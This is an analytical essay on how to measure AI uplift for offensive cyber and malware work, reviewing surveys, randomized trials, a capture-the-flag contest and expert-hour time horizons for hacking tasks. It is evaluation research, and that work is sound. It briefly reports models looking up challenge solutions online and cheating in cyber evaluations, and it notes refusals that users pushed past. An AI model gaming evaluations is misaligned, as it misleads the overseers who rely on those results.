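METR tried to measure the difference between speed and value by surveying 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, such as how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

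The median answer was 3 for speed, and between 1.4 and 2 for the three value questions. Task substitution predicts this order. If the answers are accurate, a survey only about speed would overstate the gain in value by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of both figures. METR recruited a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but didn't. Seven people answered at least 10 to two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in METR's earlier trial had overestimated how much AI helped.

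In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more output they had with AI on projects they would have worked on regardless, a wording that tried to exclude task substitution. The median answer was 4, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The comparison between speed and value in METR's survey is more informative than any of these individual figures, because the same people answered both kinds of question and a general tendency to exaggerate would raise both answers.

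### Applying the model to offensive software

No published study appears to measure $\beta$ for people who write malware, so the model can only be used to test how sensitive the answer is to $\beta$. The table assumes an eightfold rise in code.

| Share of work that was coding (β) | Limit with fixed proportions | U | U if AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
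| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

The same rise in code could mean that an attacker gets 1.5 times as much done, or more than 5 times as much. Varying $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 2 changes these estimates by less than 5%, so at this value of $M$ the attacker's mix of work affects them far more than the choice of model does.

That mix also includes designing the tool, testing it on the systems it must run on, setting up servers and other infrastructure, and running operations against targets. The shares surely vary a lot between attackers. Someone who develops tools for sale may spend most of the week coding. A group that rents ransomware from someone else may write almost no code, so its $\beta$ would be near zero and even a very large $M$ would leave $U$ close to 1.

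For some of this work, the fixed-proportions limit is probably more realistic than the Cobb-Douglas estimate. Extra code can automate part of an operation, but a longer program can't replace a test on the right system. AI may also speed up the other work, which a study that recorded only code would miss. If coding was only 20% of the job, making everything else 1.7 times as fast would raise output as much as an eightfold rise in code.

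$M$ is just as hard to find. Calculating it requires knowing how much code the same developer wrote per week before using AI, and nobody has published that figure for VoidLink's author. A novice who couldn't write the tool without AI has no such baseline, so the model can estimate speed uplift but not completion uplift.

Researchers running an uplift study could fill in some of the missing numbers by having participants log their hours for each activity, with and without AI. The logs would show where AI saves time and what share of the work it doesn't affect. If the study covers the whole job, researchers can measure the overall speed-up directly and don't need the model. Researchers can't use the model to score a dangerous-capability evaluation in which an AI system works alone, because there are no human working hours to divide between coding and everything else.

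## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Nobody knows how long VoidLink would have taken to build without AI, so any estimate of how much AI sped it up depends on a guess. Researchers can avoid that guess by running a trial, in which they compare people who do a task with AI to others who do the same task without it.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike, but people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. If researchers assign access to AI at random, the groups can differ in skill and motivation only by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The results of the group without AI then show what the other group would have achieved, on average, without it, which is a baseline that line counts and effort formulas lack.

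A trial will understate the gain from AI if the control group also benefits from it. Suppose 30% of people finish a task without AI and 48% finish with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI, 34.5% of that group will finish, and the measured gain will fall from 18 percentage points to 13.5. The control group can also benefit from AI without breaking the rules because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, search engines increasingly include AI, and participants who know each other may share what they learn. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same model version throughout, since an update halfway through would change what the study is testing.

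The simplest result of a trial is completion uplift. Researchers can also estimate speed uplift if enough people finish in both groups. When few do, they can record how many stages each person completed, which gives some information even about people who didn't finish.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

Aguirre and colleagues at RAND ran the largest of these trials to use hacking exercises, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three "attack chains", each a series of linked questions leading to a complete operation. The exercises covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and using software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

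The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers, and some in the technical tier had a background in cybersecurity. The completion gains mentioned earlier, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, come from the easiest chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provided very little information about completion uplift. Results on the harder chains might be different today. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, whereas *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that agents available in April 2026 could solve every challenge in under an hour with little guidance.

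Half of the AI group met refusals, and 40% of that half, about one in five of the whole group, needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from AI products with their safeguards in place, which is the right quantity for estimating what ordinary users can do now. A company deciding whether its model needs safeguards should instead test a version that doesn't refuse.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks.

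Pass rates at later stages can mislead, because AI can let weaker people reach those stages. Suppose that 40 of 100 people pass the first stage without AI, and 20 of those 40 pass the second. With AI, 80 pass the first stage. The 40 who would have passed it anyway now do better at the second stage, and 24 of them pass. Of the other 40, who are weaker, only 8 pass. The second-stage pass rate has fallen from 50% to 40% (32 out of 80), although AI helped at both stages. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the number who pass the second stage by everyone who started, which gives 20% without AI and 32% with it.

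### Timing only the people who finish

Speed comparisons have the same problem when they exclude people who don't finish. Suppose a trial has 40 people in each group and an eight-hour limit. Without AI, only the 10 ablest people finish, in 2 hours each. With AI, the 10 ablest finish in 1 hour each, and 10 others finish in 4 hours each. AI has made the ablest people twice as fast and enabled 10 more to finish, and nobody has done worse. But the average time among finishers has risen from 2 hours to 2.5, which makes AI appear to slow people down.

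Random assignment doesn't prevent this error. It makes the two groups of 40 alike, but the people who finish with AI are not like the people who finish without it. Several other ways of summarising the same results include everyone:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time among finishers | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Share finished within 2 hours | 25% | 25% |
| Share finished within 8 hours | 25% | 50% |
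| Time by which a quarter of the group had finished | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time, counting unfinished attempts as 8 hours | 6.5 hours | 5.25 hours |
| Hours worked by the whole group per success | 26 | 10.5 |

The share of attempts finished by a deadline is easy to understand, but it depends on the deadline, and at 2 hours the groups look identical. Counting each unfinished attempt as 8 hours understates how long those people needed, and the error is larger in the group with more failures. The ratio of the averages is 1.24 here, but it would have been 1.4 if the trial had lasted 24 hours and nobody else had finished.

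Measured in hours per success, the uplift is about 2.5. This measure suits an attacker who can hire several people, or try several times, and needs only one working result. It is less suitable for predicting how long a particular person will take.

The most complete way to handle unfinished attempts is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If a trial has an 8-hour limit, survival analysis records an unfinished attempt as taking "more than 8 hours". It then compares the share of each group still working at each point in time. A trial report should plot these shares as curves so that readers can compare the groups at a deadline they choose.

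RAND's speed ratios, 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technical participants, have this weakness. They could understate the true speed-up if AI enabled slower people to finish. They could overstate it if, for instance, refusals led weaker participants to give up, so only the most able people in the AI group finished.

### How many people a trial needs

Most of RAND's results were not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean that AI had no effect, because a small trial can easily miss a large one. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the completion rate is $p_0$ without AI and $p_1$ with it, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

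$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 30% to 48%, which matches the 18 points RAND found among novices, $n$ is about 115 per group, or 230 people in total. The 30% is assumed for illustration.

If half of RAND's participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people. A trial of that size would have only a 37% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 30% to 48%. If those were the observed rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points, a range that includes both no effect and a completion rate more than twice as high.

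Detecting smaller effects requires far larger trials. A rise from 30% to 35%, for example, takes almost 1,400 people per group to detect. Showing that novices gain more than experts is also much harder than showing that novices gain at all. If novices go from 30% to 48% and technical people from 60% to 65%, a trial would need about 430 people in each of its four groups to detect the difference between those gains. RAND's trial was far smaller.

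*Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter standard for new causal claims, a 0.5% risk of a false alarm. That would raise the number of people needed per group from 115 to about 195. Contamination would also raise it. If a quarter of the control group used AI, a trial at the usual 5% standard would need about 210 people per group.

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject this whole approach. After trying to run volunteers through a biology protocol, they concluded that uplift studies should aim to describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators are not currently using the results to make a single yes-or-no decision. Such description is valuable. RAND's finding about the first questions, for example, may be more useful to a defender than its overall completion figure. But some AI companies tie safeguards to uplift, so they need to know whether an effect is large and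 how sure they can be. As a compromise, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers with a small sample state which effects their study had the power to detect.

### Practice effects in Meta's trial

Researchers need fewer people if they test each person both with and without AI, because differences in skill between people then matter less. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported an early trial of this kind at Meta. The 62 volunteers were employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields.

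Each participant spent an hour on a hacking challenge using ordinary search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using Meta's Llama 3 405B model. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about 9 minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and took just under 2 minutes less per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant. No novice completed all the phases of either challenge.

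The main weakness is that the hour with AI always came second. Novices may have done better because they had just practised for an hour. Some sessions ran late into people's scheduled meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which could have hidden a benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that their method could detect only large effects. The model is more than two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

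The usual remedy is to randomise the order, so that half the participants start with AI. This balances the effect of practice, although people who start with AI may learn things from it that help them when they later work without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three groups of non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The first group planned without a model, then revised its plans with a model the next day. The second group planned once with a model, and the third planned once without.

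Comparing the first day's plans gives a fair estimate of how much the model helps people who start from scratch. The estimate of how much it helps people revise a plan is weaker, because nobody revised without the model and a second day of work would probably improve most plans even without it. A fourth group, revising with only public tools, would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra day.

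### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an AI-based code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

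The developers defined each task before randomization, so producing more code or splitting one job into several could not inflate the measured benefit of AI. Becker and colleagues contrast this with earlier field studies, which found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests.

Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. This is strong evidence that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect on their own work. The slowdown applies to a narrow case. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the AI tools are now far out of date.

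METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the trial's results converted to speed uplift, where 1 means no change and higher values mean faster work.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Speed uplift (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
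| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

METR warned against relying on the new figures in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). A growing share of developers did not want to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

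Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join the trial said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI (METR, 2026). One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured uplift is 1.

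The first trial may also have missed some of the work where AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR reports that this kind of selection has since become much more common.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment. They were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest, the recorded times make unaided work look faster than it was.

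Working with several agents at once also makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. A developer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent, do unrelated work for three hours while it runs, and then come back to check the result. Counting only the 20 minutes leaves out the waiting time, but counting the whole period includes three hours of productive work on something else. Some developers told METR that this made it hard to report their time.

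METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The measured speed-ups alone only weakly support this, because both confidence intervals are consistent with no effect. The claim depends mostly on METR's judgement about the missing developers and tasks, and that judgement is plausible given what participants said.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate how much selection might matter. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD estimated that the overall reduction would be 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the biggest gainers in the data. This is a reasonable sensitivity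 check, but the tasks people withheld may have been unlike any they submitted, and a ninefold or tenfold speedup on a few of them would push the figure much higher.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) is a newer pilot that compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. Researchers randomly gave each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

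Because everyone has a score at every point, researchers don't have to exclude people who never finish. However, nobody worked without AI, so the 1.8 measures the gain from one model over another. This may be the more relevant figure for a company about to release a new model, since attackers can already use the older ones, but it would be a poor estimate of how much AI has helped attackers in total.

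### Which teams gained most in the NeuroGrid contest

Contests have many more participants than trials, but organizers don't assign them to groups at random. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges, security puzzles that teams solve by finding a hidden string. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 had only human members and 120 used AI agents under human supervision. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human teams.

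Press accounts disagree about who benefited. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported weaker outcomes for less skilled teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in challenges solved. The company's own briefing, Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, gives these figures for AI teams relative to human teams:

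| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Weaker teams therefore had the largest advantage in the number of challenges solved, and the strongest teams had the largest advantage in speed. The claim that AI "hinders" beginners seems to come from a Hack The Box press release, which said that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower. But the speed figures in the briefing cover only teams that solved a challenge. If the 12.5% figure does too, it could be an example of the error described above. AI may have helped weak teams solve challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, and these slow successes would raise their average time.

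Help Net Security also reported that AI teams as a whole were slightly slower on average, whereas the briefing reports that they were 43% faster. The two figures could both be correct if the article's is a mean, because the briefing uses median times, which a few very slow successes barely affect.

Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 in an unusual way. It worked out a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human team solved. For example, if AI raises the solve rate from 40% to 60% on one challenge and from 1% to 8% on another, the ratios are 1.5 and 8, and their average is 4.75. Adding up the solves before taking the ratio gives only 1.7.

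The briefing also uses a ratio when it claims that AI's advantage peaked on medium challenges, where AI teams' solve rate was 3.89 times that of human teams. Measured in percentage points, the advantage was probably largest on the very easy challenges, where AI teams solved 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 points. Human teams solved 5.9% of the easy challenges, and if they did no better on the medium ones, the gap there was at most about 17 points.

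None of these figures shows how much of the difference in performance AI caused. Teams that had already set up agents in November 2025 may have been more skilled or more committed than the rest. If the top 5% of AI teams means 5% of the 120, the elite result comes from six teams. In a later contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account, but Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* notes that this association doesn't prove that agents caused the better performance. The same is true of the NeuroGrid results.

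### A trial of sustained building

The security trials set short challenges. Meta's participants had one hour for each challenge, RAND's had eight hours, and NeuroGrid's 72 hours covered 36 separate puzzles. Participants in these exercises attack a prepared system that somebody already knows how to break. They don't have to design a large program, keep it working as it grows or make it run on several systems, which is the kind of work at issue in claims about VoidLink. METR's first trial involved building software, but METR asked developers to split any task longer than two hours into smaller ones.

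Researchers could test sustained software development with a harmless task, such as building a program that lets an administrator monitor and update 50 laboratory computers running different versions of Linux. Like VoidLink, the program would need low-level code, add-on modules and reliable communication, but it would be visible to users and run only with the owner's permission.

Every participant would get the same written specification and a few sample tests. Before the trial, the researchers would fix a larger set of hidden acceptance tests, because a person or a model that can see every test may write code that passes the tests and does little else. Some hidden tests should run on versions of Linux that the participants haven't tried. The main result would be the number of working hours until a version first passes the hidden tests. Attempts still unfinished at the time limit of, say,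 80 hours would be recorded as taking longer than the limit. Testing a saved copy of each project every day would also show how far the unfinished ones got.

The first trial should recruit skilled developers, because too few novices might finish without AI to compare speeds. Each person would first do a half-day task without AI. The researchers would then pair people with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which person in each pair gets AI. The control group could use the internet, existing libraries and open-source code, as an attacker would, but no AI.

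To limit the problems METR had, researchers should recruit only people who agree in advance to work under either condition, and pay both groups the same. METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments and higher pay. Since each participant has a single project, nobody can do unrelated work while an agent runs. Participants could still use several agents on that project, and the researchers would record active hours and elapsed time. A third group with an older model would show how much of the gain comes from recent progress.

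Some qualities, such as whether another programmer could maintain the code, need human judgement. As in the study by Gupta and colleagues, the graders shouldn't know which group produced the work. AI-written code often has recognisable comments, so researchers should remove comments before grading and ask the graders afterwards to guess the group. If they guess correctly much more often than half the time, the blinding failed. Researchers should also publish their analysis plan, including how large an effect would count as important, before the trial starts.

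A trial like this would need fewer people than one that only counts completions, because times contain more information. Suppose that most people would finish and that their times typically differ from the median by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Detecting a speed uplift of 1.5 with 80% power would then take about 47 people per group. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, 94 people working for 80 hours would cost about $1.1 million. If the half-day task predicted half the variation in times, about half as many people would be enough.

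After a program passes, the researchers could ask for a change, such as support for another version of Linux, and measure how long it takes. Developers who had a model write code they didn't understand might lose some of their earlier advantage, unless the model could also make the change.

A harmless stand-in for writing malware would leave out some of the work, notably avoiding detection. Models would also be less likely to refuse it, so the result could overstate how much a model with safeguards would help an attacker. Testing how well performance on the stand-in predicts performance on the real task would require comparing the two under controlled conditions, which few organisations could do safely.

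These trials are also slow. RAND collected its data over about four months and published them four months later. By then, agents had solved challenges that nearly all its participants had failed to solve. A company can't run a trial of this size before every release, but it could run one occasionally and check whether quicker tests of the model alone predict how much the model helps people.

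## Task difficulty measured in expert hours

Testing a model by itself is much quicker than running a trial. Researchers give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes, but the count means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. In March 2025 METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the time it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length, in expert hours, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. Other researchers have since applied the method to hacking tasks.

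### How to calculate a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model attempts the same tasks. METR gives it six runs at each one, with limits on tokens and time.
3. Researchers fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
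4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in expert time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging it gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k \ln h - k \ln t$$

which is a straight line in the logarithm of $t$, so ordinary logistic regression can fit it. If $k$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success.

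Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and $k$ is 1. For an 80% chance of success, $(t/h)^k$ has to be 0.25, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of 8 hours, or 2 hours. If $k$ is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only half an hour:

| Length of task | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

A reader who knows only the 50% horizon can't tell these two models apart, although the first is much more reliable on short tasks.

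A model that succeeds on 50% of attempts at tasks of a given length can still always succeed on some of those tasks and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Five independent tries at 50% would give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one success, but retries would probably help little on the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

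Repeated runs of a model on the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, the figure should have been about 60%.

The expert times also have weaknesses. METR averages only successful attempts, so if slower people gave up, the recorded time is too short. Timing only the finishers in a trial causes the same error. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

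### Horizons for hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses time horizons to track how fast models are improving at finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

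Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, studied the same question with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about 3 hours.

The two studies used different tasks, experts and success levels but found similar recent doubling times, which is fairly good evidence that models are improving at roughly this rate. This agreement is weaker evidence about how long a task a model can do today.

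### The choice of experts

An earlier estimate was far lower. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks. Peters, whose work later led to Lyptus Research, did the study as a hobby project and couldn't hire professionals to do the tasks.

Only 40 of his 552 tasks had times based on human performance. Those tasks came from hacking contests, and he used the time at which the first team solved each challenge. He estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model, using the contest times as a guide for the harder tasks.

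The first team to finish is likely to be faster than a typical expert. If 100 equally skilled people attempt a challenge and their times typically differ from the median by a factor of two, the fastest would need less than a fifth of the median time just by chance. Contest teams are also highly skilled, and their members can work in parallel. However, a first-solve time may include hours the team spent on other challenges. Peters agrees that the contest times could be a significant reason for his low result.

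The later results support this. The best model in Peters's study came out in April 2025, ten months before the two models with 3-hour horizons. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, a 6-minute horizon would have grown to about 20 minutes in that time. The remaining factor of nine must come from differences between the studies, including the baseline, the tasks and the limits on the models. For example, Peters allowed each model one attempt and at most 25 tool uses on the contest challenges.

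| Study | Expert times | Success level | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Mostly estimates, some contest winners' times | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, early 2026 | Timings for over a third, estimates for the rest | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Study with ten professionals | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months |

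The doubling times agree much better than the horizons do because, under the formula, if every expert time is too short by the same factor, the horizon is too short by that factor too, but the growth rate doesn't change. Peters could therefore have been right about the 5-month doubling time even if the 6-minute horizon was wrong.

The doubling time does change, however, if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose a typical professional needs 2 hours for a task that the winning team solved in 1, and 40 hours for one that the winners solved in 10. A tenfold rise in winners' time is then a twentyfold rise in professionals' time, so a doubling time of 5 months measured in winners' time becomes 3.8 months measured in professionals' time.

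METR's experts have a different limitation. They are skilled professionals but come to each task with little background, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Somebody who already knows the code would be faster. If VoidLink's developer really had an earlier working version, a stranger's hours would overstate how long the second version would have taken that developer without AI.

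### Token budgets

For its May results, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but those results understate what newer models can do. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

Some of that rise may come from giving the model a second attempt. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the higher figure came from re-running the tasks the model had failed. Assuming one initial run per task, independent runs and $k = 1$, retrying every failure with the same budget would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. Repeated runs of a task usually give similar results, so the true effect of a retry should be smaller. A cleaner test would re-run every task at the larger budget, including those the model had solved.

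McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, avoided this problem by recording how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. They gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 hacking challenges, with five runs per challenge. All ten models were still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens.

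That article also recalculated the horizons. For the best models, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 5 months to about 3. In May the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks.

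A fixed token budget distorts the curve because longer tasks need more tokens and run out first. It is unclear how many more they need. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which implies that a 40-hour task needs at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. But it also describes hour-long tasks as using millions of tokens and week-long work as using billions, a difference of about a thousandfold. These two descriptions would lead an evaluator to set very different budgets for week-long tasks.

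The right budget depends on the purpose. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, and results at high budgets about well-funded ones. They recommend reporting performance as a curve across all budgets. This seems right for offensive software, since any claim about uplift has to specify the actor. However, their runs assume that the model finds out whether each answer is correct. An attacker often gets such feedback when breaking into a system, but not when judging whether a program will stay hidden for months.

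### Running out of hard tasks

Researchers can't calculate a horizon unless the model fails some tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more when it tested the spring 2026 models. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

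Six tasks are too few on their own to establish an 80% horizon of eight hours or more, even when the model solves every one. If we treat them as a random sample of long tasks, a model that solves all six could still have a true success rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence.

METR has the same difficulty with software. It enlarged its task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but a month later described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's chart ends with Mythos Preview in May 2026.

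The old suites can still rank weaker models. In July AISI used its narrow tasks to show that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), performed about as well as Opus 4.6 had four months earlier. AISI now tests the strongest models on harder simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

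Existing challenges are an easy source of new tasks, but their solutions are often online. Peters caught models searching the web for solutions until he restricted network access, and he thinks many of his tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An attacker wouldn't mind a model looking up the answer, but a new target has no published answer. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts as well as count the successes. METR has several people check suspicious runs before it calculates a horizon.

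### Hours as a scale of difficulty

The main alternative to measuring difficulty in hours is to label tasks by the skill they seem to need. In December 2025 AISI reported that models had gone from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 (less than a year's experience) to expert-level ones in 2025 (typically ten years or more). Such labels are easy to understand, but two specialists may label the same task differently, and nobody can calculate how many times harder "expert" is than "apprentice". Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a model's time horizon has doubled.

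AISI defends expert times as more objective than other measures of difficulty. The argument is strong where someone has timed the experts, but much weaker where the times are estimates, because an estimate is a judgement, much like a difficulty label.

Peters defends the measure differently, arguing that policymakers immediately understand a statement like "current models can do a 6-minute task half the time" and can then ask when models will manage tasks that take an hour or a day.

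Equal proportional increases in expert hours may not reflect equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating from the data how difficulty for a model rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

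If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, models could pass through it quickly, which would make progress seem to accelerate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would be in the middle of it. Part of the drop in AISI's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months could then come from the scale used to measure difficulty.

The same paper gives a good reason to trust METR's overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities without converting them to hours, and the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart seems to rank the models well and show steady improvement. The hours on its axis are less certain, and tasks longer than a day might not follow the pattern of the shorter ones.

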